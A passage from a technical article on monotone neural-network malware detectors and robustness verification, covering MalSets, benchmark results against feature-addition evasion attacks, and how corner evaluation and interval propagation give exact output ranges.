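Convexity is a weaker explanation for the losses on Android apps, where every feature is 0 or 1. On those values, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, the same as the minimum. A network can represent any rule built from "and" and "or" by using one such neuron for each combination of features that should trigger a detection, then summing the outputs. This takes only one hidden layer with non-negative weights, although it may need a very large number of neurons. Replacing counts with features such as "opened at least 32 files", as *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* does, removes the convexity limit in the same way.

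In a non-negative ReLU network with yes/no features, a feature adds at least as much to the score of a large app as to the score of a smaller app whose features the large one also has. A large benign app with many faintly suspicious features can therefore reach a high score, and the network has no negative weights to lower it.

### MalSets: keep the strongest evidence, not the sum

Herzog and colleagues start from the Android network of Grosse and colleagues, whose first layer adds up one list of 200 learned numbers per feature. They confirmed this by rebuilding trained networks as explicit sums over features and getting exactly the same results without retraining.

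The sum lets an attacker hide evidence through the cancellation and accumulation described earlier. Under the strongest attack, the share of neurons that were active fell from 28% to 13% among those that raise the malware score on average, and rose from 18% to 29% among those that lower it. Accumulation can also hurt a monotone detector that nobody is attacking. A neuron's total of 5 may come from one feature worth 5 or from a hundred features worth 0.05 each. Taking the maximum instead of the sum separates the two cases, giving 5 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

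MalSets is built around that maximum. It uses a general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI, left unchanged during training, to turn the name of each feature, such as a permission or a web address, into 3,072 numbers. A small unconstrained network reduces these to 200, and the max pooling and monotone last layer described earlier turn them into a score.

If $r_j(S)$ is the pooled value in position $j$ for the original app, $r_j(o)$ the same value for the added content and $w_j$ the weight, the addition raises the score (before the final sigmoid) by

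$$\sum_j w_j \max\big(0,\; r_j(o) - r_j(S)\big).$$

Added content counts only where it exceeds the strongest evidence already present, so it raises a large app's score less than that of a smaller app contained in it. In a non-negative ReLU network, it raises the larger app's score more.

The text encoder addresses a separate problem, which is that most detectors of this kind read only a fixed vocabulary, usually 10,000 features chosen during training. In the dataset that Herzog and colleagues used, this vocabulary covers a median of 28% of an app's features in the training year, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occur in the training year. The encoder can convert any string to numbers, so a new web address can count as evidence if it resembles known malicious ones.

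#### The benchmark

The dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024. An app counts as malware if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flag it, and about one in ten apps meets this threshold. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021 and tuned on apps from the first half of 2022. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, a simulated analyst labelled 400 more apps, and the detectors were retrained with the new labels. For most detectors, these were the apps with the least certain predictions.

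Five attacks added code from benign apps, making up to 100 additions per app. They differ mainly in what the attacker knows. Against the ordinary network, the average success rate was 49.5% for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and 76.8% for one who knows which features it uses. Two attacks that can also query the detector for scores averaged 30.2% and 99.4%, and a white-box attack, with full knowledge of the detector, averaged 100%. Herzog and colleagues calculated these rates from the features that each piece of code adds, without building every altered app.

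The table shows how each change affected F1 on unaltered apps and evasion by the white-box attacker.

| Detector | Features it reads | F1 | White-box evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10,000 | 37.5 | 100% |
| Non-negative output layer only | 10,000 | 17.5 | 100% |
| All weights non-negative | 10,000 | 13.1 | 0% |
| Max pooling, unconstrained last layer | 10,000 | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| Max pooling, monotone last layer | 10,000 | 36.9 | 0% |
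| Max pooling and text encoder, unconstrained last layer | all | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | all | 38.4 | 0% |
| MalSets with a sum instead of the maximum | all | 36.3 | 0% |

None of the five attacks evaded the fully monotone detectors, as proved for attacks that only add features. Constraining only the output layer was the worst choice, because it lowered F1 by 20 points and gave no protection against the white-box attacker.

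Monotonicity cannot be the main reason the non-negative network's F1 was only 13.1, because the max-pooled detector with a monotone last layer is also monotone, uses the same 10,000 features, and scored 36.9. On those features, a linear detector with non-negative weights scored 23.6 and monotone boosted trees scored 23.9, so the network's additional non-negative layers seem to have lowered its score. More flexible monotone output layers didn't help. With a min-max network at the output, which is free of the convexity limit, the network's F1 was 10.7.

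It is harder to say which part of MalSets made the difference. Replacing the maximum with a sum lowers the score by only 2.1 points. With a sum, MalSets is a linear detector that computes each feature's non-negative weight from the feature's name, and it still scores 36.3. Some of the gain over the older network comes from training, because Herzog and colleagues also changed the optimizer, gave malware more weight and updated the detector differently each month. During the tuning months, MalSets lost 11 points of F1 when they trained it with the older network's optimizer and loss.

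The text encoder is also less important for F1 than the design suggests. A max-pooled monotone detector with a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 features and no text encoder scored 40.5, slightly more than MalSets. The encoder and the open vocabulary mainly improve how well the detector's confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. On the researchers' measure of this separation, where lower is better, MalSets scored 6.7 and the fixed-vocabulary detector 8.6. The approach also doesn't depend on OpenAI's encoder, which dates from 2024 and might have learned about apps from the test period. In the unconstrained version, three encoders that predate the dataset, including one with no learned model, did as well or slightly better.

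MalSets beat ten of the twelve existing detectors on unaltered apps. The best of the twelve, DRMD, had an F1 score of 43.6, but the white-box attack evaded it every time. The fairest comparison is with the unconstrained version of MalSets, which scored 48.1. Resistance to additions therefore still lowers F1 by almost 10 points, or a fifth. The relative loss was 23% for the linear detector, 37% for boosted trees and 65% for the non-negative network.

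Monthly retraining also narrows the gap, by helping the unconstrained twin recover from attacks. When the white-box attacker altered every malicious app and some of the altered apps reached the analyst for labelling, the twin recovered to an F1 of 36.7, close to the 38.4 of MalSets. Against an attacker who also tried to keep altered apps away from the analyst, it reached 30.3. A defender who retrains every month with correct labels therefore gains less from the guarantee than one would expect from the 96.5% evasion rate, but has to rely on attacked apps being among the few hundred that the analyst sees.

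### How many errors the conflicts explain

Herzog and colleagues also measured how often malicious apps conflict with benign ones. They describe the conflict as a transplant of all of a malicious app's features into a benign app, which a monotone detector would then have to score at least as high as the malicious one. This conflict arises for 32% of malicious apps with the 10,000-feature vocabulary, 14% with 100,000 features, and 3% with all features. These are the malicious apps with at least one link in the linked pairs above. The share falls as the vocabulary grows because extra features can only remove links.

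The 32% is an upper limit on the malware that a monotone detector must miss. Missing all of those apps would resolve every conflict, but fewer errors may be enough. The apps in this dataset have up to 36,265 features, and one huge benign app could conflict with hundreds of small malicious ones. Flagging that benign app by mistake would then resolve all of those conflicts.

Reducing conflicts does not always improve detection. For the monotone detector with the text encoder, F1 rose from 35.0 to 38.6 as the share of conflicts fell from 32% to 14%, but was 38.4 when the share fell further to 3%. One likely reason is that many features, such as an app's own component names, occur in only one app. If a malicious app has such a feature and a benign app lacks it, the two no longer conflict, but a detector that relied on the feature would only have memorized the malicious app.

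A statistical version of the same problem remains. Suppose 60% of apps with a and b are malicious, but only 5% of those that also have c. An ordinary detector can use c to clear most of the benign apps, but a monotone detector cannot, even if no two apps in its training data form an exact conflicting pair. With all features available, exact conflicts affect at most 3% of malware, so most of the 10-point gap between MalSets and its twin probably comes from features like c that suggest an app is benign.

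### Loosening the constraint

Some designs recover benign evidence by applying the constraint less strictly. They differ in how much of the guarantee they keep.

#### Penalties instead of hard limits

The penalties on negative weights described earlier give no guarantee. The best penalized network in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* let through 18.86% of attacked malware, missed 11.15% of unaltered malware and flagged 1.71% of benign apps. All three rates were worse than with the strict constraint.

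Liu and colleagues penalize the network wherever its score falls as an input rises, then try to prove that the trained network is monotone over the entire range of inputs. If the proof fails, they increase the penalty and train again. A network that passes is guaranteed to be monotone even if some of its weights are negative, so it isn't limited to convex functions. On 27 two-variable functions, these networks fitted better than non-negative networks and lattice networks did. However, the proof gets harder as the network grows, and the conflicting pairs remain a problem, as they do for every monotone function.

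#### Constraining only what an attacker can add

Partial monotonicity keeps the guarantee for the constrained features and reduces the number of conflicts. A malicious and a benign file conflict only if they have the same value for every unconstrained feature and the benign file has an equal or higher value for every constrained one.

Suppose attackers cannot add feature c in the example with seven apps. M1 lacks c while B1 and B3 have it, so the links from M1 to B1 and B3 disappear. Both remaining links involve B2, so the minimum number of errors falls from two to one. One detector with a single error flags apps with e, apps with both a and d, and apps with a and b but not c. Attackers cannot exploit the "not c" condition because they cannot add c.

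The researchers who sorted the features of Windows programs made their detector monotone in every feature it used. They could have lifted the constraint from any features that an attacker can neither increase nor decrease. This would have kept the guarantee and might have recovered some accuracy, but they did not test it.

#### Pairing a monotone detector with an ordinary one

The either-one rule, described earlier, keeps the guarantee for everything the monotone detector catches. It can also handle a conflicting pair in a way that neither partial monotonicity nor a better network can. The ordinary detector can flag the malicious app with {a, b} while both detectors clear the benign app with {a, b, c}. An attacker can still hide the malicious app by adding c, but otherwise the defender catches it.

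The amount of guaranteed detection depends on how the defender divides the permitted false positives between the two detectors. In one combination in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, the monotone detector caught 51.4% of malware and the pair caught 73.8%, with about 1.1% false positives. In another with almost the same false positive rate, the monotone detector caught 62.0% and the pair 70.2%. The defender could gain more than 10 points of guaranteed detection by giving up less than 4 points of detection on unaltered files. In a third combination, the monotone detector caught only 37.2% and the pair 72.2%, which is less than the pair caught in the first combination, although false positives were also slightly lower.

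Requiring both detectors to flag a file would lose the guarantee, because an attacker could then evade detection by fooling only the ordinary one. Herzog and colleagues did not test MalSets under the either-one rule, but its unconstrained version would be an obvious second detector. The two could share the text encoder, and the unconstrained version would restore the detection that MalSets loses on unaltered apps.

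## Exact robustness checks for monotone networks

A low evasion rate shows only that the attacks tried rarely worked. *Robustness verification* requires a proof that no change in a stated set alters a detector's verdict on a given file. For ordinary neural networks, such proofs can take impractically long to find, and fast tools often fail to find them. For a monotone detector, many of these proofs require only one or two evaluations of the score.

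### What a verifier has to prove

The usual set of changes is a *box*, in which each feature $x_i$ can take any value between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, independently of the others. For additions, $l_i$ is the feature's value in the original file and $u_i$ is the highest value that additions can give it. For small changes, each feature can move up or down by at most $\varepsilon$.

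A *certified radius* is a value of $\varepsilon$ for which a verifier has proved that the verdict cannot change. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from the exact radius, the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the verdict holds. A certified radius can be smaller than the exact one but never larger. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the detector is fragile or that the verifier is weak, and we cannot tell which from the radius alone.

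### Why ordinary networks are hard to verify

A ReLU neuron either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs 0. If we knew which each neuron did, the network would reduce to a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, could quickly find its lowest score. But neurons switch on and off as the input varies within the box. The Android network of Grosse and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, has up to $2^{400}$ on/off patterns.

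Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether any input in the box changes a ReLU network's verdict is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Given the right on/off pattern of the ReLUs, linear programming can quickly confirm that such an input exists, but every known method for finding that pattern takes exponential time in the worst case. Proving robustness means showing that no such input exists, which makes it co-NP-complete, although many papers simply call verification NP-complete.

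The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. Wurm's network has one input per variable. From each input it computes one number for the variable and another for its negation, at least one of which is always 0. It then adds the three numbers in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and adds the capped sums. With $n$ clauses, the output can reach $n$ if the puzzle has a solution and cannot exceed $n-1$ otherwise. A verifier that could prove the output stays below $n - \tfrac12$ whenever it does would therefore identify every unsolvable puzzle.

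The network computes "not C" as 1 minus the value of C, which requires a negative weight. Without "not", the puzzle is trivial, because setting every variable to true satisfies every clause. Monotone networks are easy to verify on a box for essentially the same reason.

#### Tools that may answer "unknown"

Xiao and colleagues divide verifiers into two kinds. A *complete* verifier finds the exact answer but can take a very long time. An *incomplete* verifier saves time by over-approximating. It computes a range that contains every score the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the verifier has proved the verdict. If the range crosses the threshold, the real scores still might not, so the verifier reports "unknown".

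*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. One output actually lies between 0.127 and 0.392, but a standard approximation puts it between 0.039 and 0.495, a range 72% wider. If the threshold were 0.1, no input in the box could change the verdict, but a verifier using this approximation could not prove this.

The strongest tools start with an approximation and split the box or the neurons' on/off states into cases wherever the approximation is too loose, but they still run out of time. In the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150 points, and a timeout or "unknown" scored 0. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by the organizers Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), still describes neural network verification as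 an open problem.

### The two corners of a box

Let $f$ be a monotone score and $x$ any input in the box. Every feature satisfies $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$, so monotonicity gives

$$f(l) \le f(x) \le f(u).$$

The lowest corner $l$ and the highest corner $u$ both belong to the box, so the score reaches both limits. Evaluating the network at these two corners therefore gives the score's exact range over the box.

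Only one of the two corners is needed to check a verdict. If the detector flags the original file, the verdict holds throughout the box exactly when $f(l)$ reaches the threshold. If the detector clears the file, the verdict holds exactly when $f(u)$ stays below it. When the check fails, the corner itself is a counterexample, so the answer is never "unknown". A box over DREBIN's 545,333 yes/no features has $2^{545{,}333}$ corners, but because the network is monotone, only one has to be checked.

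The argument requires only that the score be monotone, so it also applies to monotone trees, min-max networks and MalSets. If raising a feature can only lower the score, the worst case for a flagged file has that feature at its upper limit instead of its lower one.

The result is exact for the box, which may contain feature lists that no file can produce. As explained earlier, this does not weaken a proof, but a counterexample is weaker evidence because the defender must still find out whether a working file with those features exists.

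#### Additions alone

If the attacker can only increase features, the lowest corner is the original file, whose score the detector computed when it flagged the file. That score is therefore enough to prove robustness to additions, without further computation. A box treats the features as varying independently, but the proof holds even if they do not.

The share of malware that a monotone detector provably still catches after any additions therefore equals its ordinary detection rate. With an unconstrained detector, the defender would have to run a verifier on each file, and some runs could return "unknown".

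The guarantee does not extend to benign files. If a monotone detector flags any file, it must also flag an input with every feature at its maximum. An attacker who wants false alarms, like the one Maiorca and colleagues describe, can therefore always cause them if there is no limit on additions. If each feature has a limit, evaluating the detector with all features at their limits shows whether a particular benign file is safe from this attack.

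### A worked certified radius

The three-input network introduced earlier has two hidden neurons and the score

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 + x_3) - 1.$$

The network flags a file when the score is 0 or more, and a file with features $(1, 1, 0.5)$ scores 1.25. Suppose each feature may change by up to 0.2 in either direction.

| | Features | First neuron | Second neuron | Score |
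|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest corner | (0.8, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| Original file | (1, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Highest corner | (1.2, 1.2, 0.7) | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.95 |

The exact range is [0.55, 1.95]. All of it is above the threshold, so 0.2 is a certified radius.

To find the largest one, let the change be $\varepsilon$. At the lowest corner, $(1-\varepsilon,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 0.5-\varepsilon)$, the first neuron outputs $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and the second $2.5 - 3\varepsilon$, as long as both stay positive. The lowest score is then

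$$(1 - 2\varepsilon) + 0.5\,(2.5 - 3\varepsilon) - 1 = 1.25 - 3.5\,\varepsilon.$$

It reaches 0 at $\varepsilon = 1.25/3.5 = 5/14$, or about 0.357. Both neurons are still positive there, so the formula holds and 5/14 is the exact radius. For any larger $\varepsilon$, the network classifies the lowest corner as benign.

This radius suits counts and measurements. If the features have different scales, the defender can give each one its own unit, such as 1 import or 100 bytes, and measure $\varepsilon$ in those units. The radius is much less informative for yes/no features, because a radius below 1 doesn't allow the attacker to flip any of them and a radius of 1 allows the attacker to flip them all. Limiting how many features can change would be more informative, but the inputs allowed by such a limit do not form a box.

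#### Bisection

In a larger network, neurons switch off as $\varepsilon$ grows, so no single formula gives the lowest score. Bisection can still locate the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the verdict holds, because the lowest score cannot rise as the box grows, so a verdict that fails at one $\varepsilon$ also fails at every larger one.

1. Start with a radius at which the verdict holds, such as 0, and one at which it fails.
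2. Evaluate the lowest corner for the radius halfway between them.
3. If the file is still flagged, the midpoint replaces the smaller radius. Otherwise it replaces the larger one.
4. Repeat until the two radii are close enough.

In the example, the verdict fails at a radius of 1, where the lower limits stop at zero because no feature can be negative. It also fails at 0.5 (score −0.5), holds at 0.25 (score 0.375), fails at 0.375 (score −0.0625) and holds at 0.3125 (score about 0.156). These four midpoints put the largest safe radius between 0.3125 and 0.375. After 20 midpoints, which take about 20 evaluations, the gap is less than a millionth. For a file that the detector clears, the same procedure works with the highest corner.

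*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that verifiers for ordinary networks also search this way. But each step of their search requires solving a full verification problem. An incomplete verifier has to treat an "unknown" result as a failure, so its search can stop well short of the exact radius.

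### Interval propagation

A defender with a non-negative network can get the same exact range from a standard tool that knows nothing about monotonicity. *Interval propagation* is among the simplest and cheapest over-approximations. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron adds up inputs $g_i$ with weights $w_i$ and a bias $b$, and each $g_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The lower limit of the sum is

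$$\sum_{w_i \ge 0} w_i\, l_i \;+\; \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, u_i \;+\; b,$$

because a negative weight does the most to reduce the sum when its input is as high as possible. The upper limit swaps $l_i$ and $u_i$. Applying the activation function to both limits gives the range that the next layer receives. The appendix of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) sets out the rule in the same form, with the positive and negative weights separated.

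If no weight is negative, the second sum disappears. The lower limit then depends only on lower limits, so the tool does the same arithmetic as the network would on the lowest corner. The same is true of the upper limits and the highest corner. Interval propagation therefore gives the exact range for a network with no negative weights, however many layers it has. In the example above, it gives [0.6, 1.4] for the first neuron, [1.9, 3.1] for the second and [0.55, 1.95] for the score.

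#### How mixed signs loosen the limits

With mixed signs, the limits can be far too wide. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

on the unit box, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The two neurons are identical, so the result is always 0. Interval propagation correctly finds that each neuron lies between 0 and 2. It then subtracts the second range from the first as though the neurons could vary independently, which gives [−2, 2]. The lower limit would need the first neuron at 0 and the second at 2 for the same input. If the minus sign were a plus, the computed range would be [0, 4] and exact, because both neurons reach their lowest values at one corner and their highest at the other.

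The computed range of each neuron in a single layer is exact even with negative weights. For example, $x_1 - x_2$ has the range [−1, 1] on the unit box because the inputs can vary independently. The overestimate arises in later layers, which combine neurons that depend on the same inputs.

Corner evaluation is exact for more networks than interval propagation is. The score $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ is monotone despite its negative weight. For $x_1$ between 0 and 1, corner evaluation gives the exact range [0, 1], while interval propagation gives [−1, 2]. But to use corner evaluation here, the defender must know that the score is monotone and can't infer this from the signs of the weights.

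### NeWise: straight lines around a curved activation

Many verifiers use a more elaborate method than intervals, enclosing each activation function between two straight lines over the range of values the neuron can receive. Combining the lines from all layers bounds the whole network between two linear functions of its input, which are easy to minimize or maximize over a box. Zhang and colleagues studied how to choose these lines for the sigmoid and two other S-shaped activations, and built a tool called NeWise.

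#### Why the closest lines are not always best

An obvious way to choose the lines is to keep them as close to the curve as possible, for instance by minimizing the area between the lines. For a sigmoid neuron whose sum $z$ lies between −2 and 2, one such upper line is $0.204z + 0.527$. It follows the curve closely in the middle but reaches 0.935 at $z = 2$, where the sigmoid is 0.881. The line tangent to the curve at $z = 2$ has the correct value there but lies well above the curve elsewhere.

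Zhang and colleagues tried both choices of lines on a small network with mixed weights, which is robust if the difference between its two outputs stays positive. The closer lines bounded the difference between −0.079 and 6.073, which does not prove robustness because the lower bound is negative. The lines touching the curve at its ends gave bounds of 0.177 and 5.817, which prove robustness. A numerical search found a mixture of the two that narrowed the range to between 0.307 and 5.693.

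They also compared three existing tools on 20 ordinary sigmoid networks. VeriNet certified the largest average radius on 13 networks, DeepCert on the other 7, and RobustVerifier on none.

#### Two kinds of tightness

Zhang and colleagues therefore define tightness in two ways:

- *Network-wise tightness* concerns the final result. A choice of lines is the tightest in this sense if no other choice gives any output a higher lower limit or a lower upper limit.
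- *Neuron-wise tightness* concerns a single activation. The upper line must meet the curve at the highest value of $z$, and the lower line must meet it at the lowest value. Among the lines that do, the tightest encloses the least area.

For a network with one hidden layer, a gradient-based search can find the network-wise tightest lines. With more layers, the search becomes a non-convex optimization problem and can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. Neuron-wise tightest lines are easy to choose because each neuron needs only a simple rule. Where the curve bends only one way, one line joins the two ends and the other is a tangent at one end. Otherwise, both lines are tangents.

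Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the easy choice is also the best possible one for the network as a whole:

1. In the first layer, the weights leaving any one input all have the same sign.
2. In every later layer, all weights are non-negative.

A non-negative network meets both conditions. So does a network that reverses some inputs, so that they can only lower the score.

#### Why the result equals two evaluations

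For a network with no negative weights, NeWise's lower bound over a box of inputs is the network's score at the corner where every input is smallest, and its upper bound is the score at the corner where every input is largest.

1. At the lowest corner, every neuron in the first hidden layer receives the lowest sum it can receive anywhere in the box.
2. Each lower line meets its curve at exactly that value, so it gives the neuron's true output.
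3. The next layer combines these true outputs with non-negative weights. Its sums are therefore also correct, and they are the lowest possible.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the combined lower function equals the real network at the lowest corner.

The combined function never decreases as an input increases, because the lines have no negative slopes and the network has no negative weights. Its minimum over the box is therefore $f(l)$, at the lowest corner. The same steps with the upper lines give a maximum of $f(u)$. If some inputs are reversed, their upper and lower limits are swapped.

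This also proves the theorem for boxes. A valid lower limit cannot exceed a score the network reaches, so no choice of lines can improve on $f(l)$. The published proof uses the same two corners, labeled $x_{min}$ and $x_{max}$.

### Tests of NeWise

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights. They took the first 100 test images from each of three standard datasets and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each image, every tool searched for the certified radius, the largest change per pixel under which it could prove that the classification stays the same. NeWise certified a larger average radius than the other three tools on every network. The table shows five of the 22 networks, including those with the largest and smallest gains.

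| Network | NeWise | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 0.0312 | 0.0188 | 0.0194 | 0.0159 |
| Small color photos, 9 layers of 100 | 0.0315 | 0.0211 | 0.0214 | 0.0192 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0064 |
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers of 700 | 0.0037 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0029 |
| Small color photos, 3-layer convolutional | 0.0185 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |

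The largest gain in an average was 96.22%, over RobustVerifier on the clothing images. On that same network, the gain over VeriNet, the best competing method, was about 61%. The gains were under 3% on the convolutional network in the last row.

The much larger improvement in the paper's abstract, "up to 251.28%", is an increase in the *standard deviation* of the certified radii across images, for a digit classifier with tanh activations. Zhang and colleagues treat a larger spread as a sign that a method is more sensitive to differences between images, but it does not mean that the network withstands larger changes. For the same classifier and rival method, the average radius rose by 171%. The largest gain in average radius for any tanh network was 207.77%, where NeWise certified 0.0032 and RobustVerifier 0.0010.

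Because the exact output ranges were available from two evaluations, these tests mainly measure how much the other tools lose on an easy problem. NeWise took between 0.14 and 118 seconds per image. The slowest network had 2,110 neurons, and 40 ordinary passes through it, enough to evaluate both corners at 20 steps of a bisection, would take well under a second. (An image classifier has several outputs. Exact ranges for each of them don't always settle which is largest, so the certified radii in these tests need not be exact.)

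Zhang and colleagues cite malware and spam detectors as a reason to study non-negative networks, but none of the tests used malware or spam. The non-negative constraint also suits images poorly. Accuracy was about 90% on digits and 85% on clothing, but only about 40% on the color photos, so some of the certified networks were poor classifiers.

#### What the theorem adds

For a defender with a non-negative detector and a box of changes, evaluating the corners is simpler and faster than running NeWise. The theorem is still useful for understanding general verifiers because it shows that a line-based tool gives exact limits for these networks when each line is exact at the end that determines the limit. A tool whose lines lack this property can report half the radius that another tool certifies, and a defender might wrongly conclude that the detector is fragile.

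The same lines also work for ReLU networks. If a neuron's sum can be negative or positive, the lower line is 0 and the upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over the sum's range. The lower line equals the ReLU at the lower end of that range and the upper line equals it at the upper end, as required.

NeWise's lines also describe the network over the whole box, whereas the corners give only two numbers. A verifier can minimize the lower function over a set that is not a box, or use the lines inside a larger network that is only partly monotone. The theorem doesn't establish how tight the result is in a partly monotone network. In tests with mixed weights, NeWise outperformed the competing tools on all 11 convolutional networks, but on all 9 fully connected ones its average certified radii were 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet. Xiao and colleagues later reported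 radii up to 63.70% larger than NeWise's on general convolutional networks.

### Verification work that exploits monotonicity

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build networks that are easy to verify without being monotone. Each one is a difference $p - q$ of two monotone networks, so it can rise or fall as an input increases. Over a box, its output must lie between

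$$p(l) - q(u) \quad\text{and}\quad p(u) - q(l).$$

These limits are always valid but not always exact, because $p$ and $q$ may not reach their extremes at the same input. Their looseness depends on how the network splits the function. For example, $1 - |x - 1|$ ranges from 0 to 1 when $x$ lies between 0 and 2. Writing it as $x - 2\max(x-1, 0)$ gives the limits [−2, 2], while writing it as $\min(x, 1) - \max(x-1, 0)$ gives [−1, 1].

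Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add a penalty for wide limits during training. In one test, the limits without the penalty were 82% wider than the range found by sampling. A small penalty reduced this to 2.4% without reducing accuracy. In a separate comparison on eight-layer networks, their limits averaged 5% wider than the sampled range, compared with 26% for CROWN, a widely used line-based method, and were 256 times faster to compute. An optimized version of CROWN was only 0.2% too wide but took 20,600 times as long. The method did badly on shallow networks. With two layers, its limits were almost six times the sampled range.

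Interval propagation gives the same limits for these networks, as expected from the sign-constrained weights in each half. In these tests it took 10 to 11 times as long as evaluating the corners. Fingerhut and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had used enforced monotonicity for formal verification before, but this claim overlooks NeWise.

They tested the formula only on predicting numerical quantities, such as the state of a pendulum, but it applies directly to malware detectors. There, $p$ could collect evidence of malware and $q$ evidence that a file is benign. The two-output softmax detector described earlier has this form, with $p = 2x_1$ and $q = 3x_2$. If an attacker can only add features, the score cannot fall below $p(x) - q(u)$, where $x$ is the original file and $u$ has every feature the attacker can add. For a file with only $x_1$, this bound is $2 - 3 = -1$, which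 correctly shows that adding $x_2$ can hide it. For a file with $x_1 = 2$, the bound is $4 - 3 = 1$, so the file stays flagged. Such a detector has no general guarantee against additions, but evaluating $p(x)$ and $q(u)$ can show whether a particular detection is safe from them.

*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies corner checks to safety in control engineering. It trains monotone networks to separate a system's safe states from its unsafe ones, and divides the possible states into boxes. In a box of starting states, the network's value at the highest corner must be below one limit, and in a box of unsafe states, its value at the lowest corner must reach another. A further condition, also checked at corners, covers how the system moves from one state to the next. Unlike earlier methods based on sampled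 data, this one can give a guarantee without an estimate of how fast the functions can change between test points.

Monotonicity can help even when only individual neurons are monotone. *BernBRS* (2026) verifies networks with polynomial activation functions, which may rise over some inputs and fall over others. The tool checks the polynomial's coefficients to see whether a neuron only rises or only falls over the interval of inputs it can receive. If so, the neuron's outputs at the two ends of that interval give its exact output range. Some monotone neurons fail this check, and the tool then uses looser bounds.

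Verification of malware detectors has developed separately from this work. The 2025 competition included a malware benchmark, MalBeWare, with networks of 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a general-purpose verifier, introduces another benchmark for detectors that read fixed features of a file. The changes this benchmark permits include appending benign bytes, an attack that non-negative networks are meant to stop.

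## Robustness checks that stay hard with non-negative weights

Corner checks are exact when each feature can change independently of the others, but many realistic limits on an attacker do not have that form. An attacker who has to rewrite code to remove a feature may manage three removals but not thirty, in any combination. No single corner is then the worst case. (Unlimited removals would form a box, but its lowest corner is an empty file, which any useful detector clears.)

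### Removing up to k features

Monotonicity still simplifies this problem, because adding features never lowers the score and so cannot help an attacker who also removes features. If the detector flags a file no matter which $k$ features the attacker removes, it also flags the file when the attacker adds any number of features as well. This includes swapping $k$ features for others.

For a linear detector with yes/no features, the worst-case removal of $k$ features takes out the $k$ with the largest weights among those present. Suppose a file has four features with weights 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the bias is −4, and the detector flags scores of 0 or more. The file scores 3. Removing the heaviest feature lowers the score to 0, which the detector still flags, and removing the two heaviest lowers it to −2. The detector therefore still flags the file after any one feature is removed, but not after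 every possible removal of two.

In a network with hidden layers, this ranking can fail because the effect of removing one feature depends on which others are already gone. The following proof is original rather than taken from a published source, as are the other short derivations below that name no source. Draw a graph whose nodes are features, and let the network compute

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{links } uv} \mathrm{ReLU}(x_u + x_v - 1),$$

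flagging a file at 1 or above. Every weight is +1. Each neuron outputs 1 if both its features are present and 0 otherwise, so the score counts the links with both ends present. To clear a file that has all the features, the attacker must remove at least one end of every link. The fewest removals that do this form a minimum vertex cover, as in the earlier analysis of conflicting pairs. There, links joined only malicious files to benign ones, which made the problem easy. Here they can join any two features, and the problem is NP-hard.

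With three features, all linked to one another, the score is 3. Removing one feature leaves one link and a score of 1, so the detector still flags the file and the attacker has to remove two features to evade detection.

A common shortcut makes the search easy by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1. If all three features are ½, every neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(½ + ½ - 1) = 0$, so a total removal of 1.5 brings the score to 0. An app either has a permission or doesn't, so the true answer is 2. Rounding up gives the right answer here but not in larger graphs. With four features all linked to one another, setting each to ½ is a total removal of 2, but the attacker must remove three whole features, because removing only two leaves a linked pair. With 100 such features, the totals are 50 and 99. The shortcut never overstates robustness, but it can make a detector look about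 twice as fragile as it is.

MalSets has the same difficulty, although it takes the maximum in each position instead of a sum. A position's value falls only after the attacker removes every feature that has that maximum value. Choosing which features to remove can then be as hard as finding a large group of mutually linked nodes in a graph, which is also NP-hard.

#### A greedy method that is not exact

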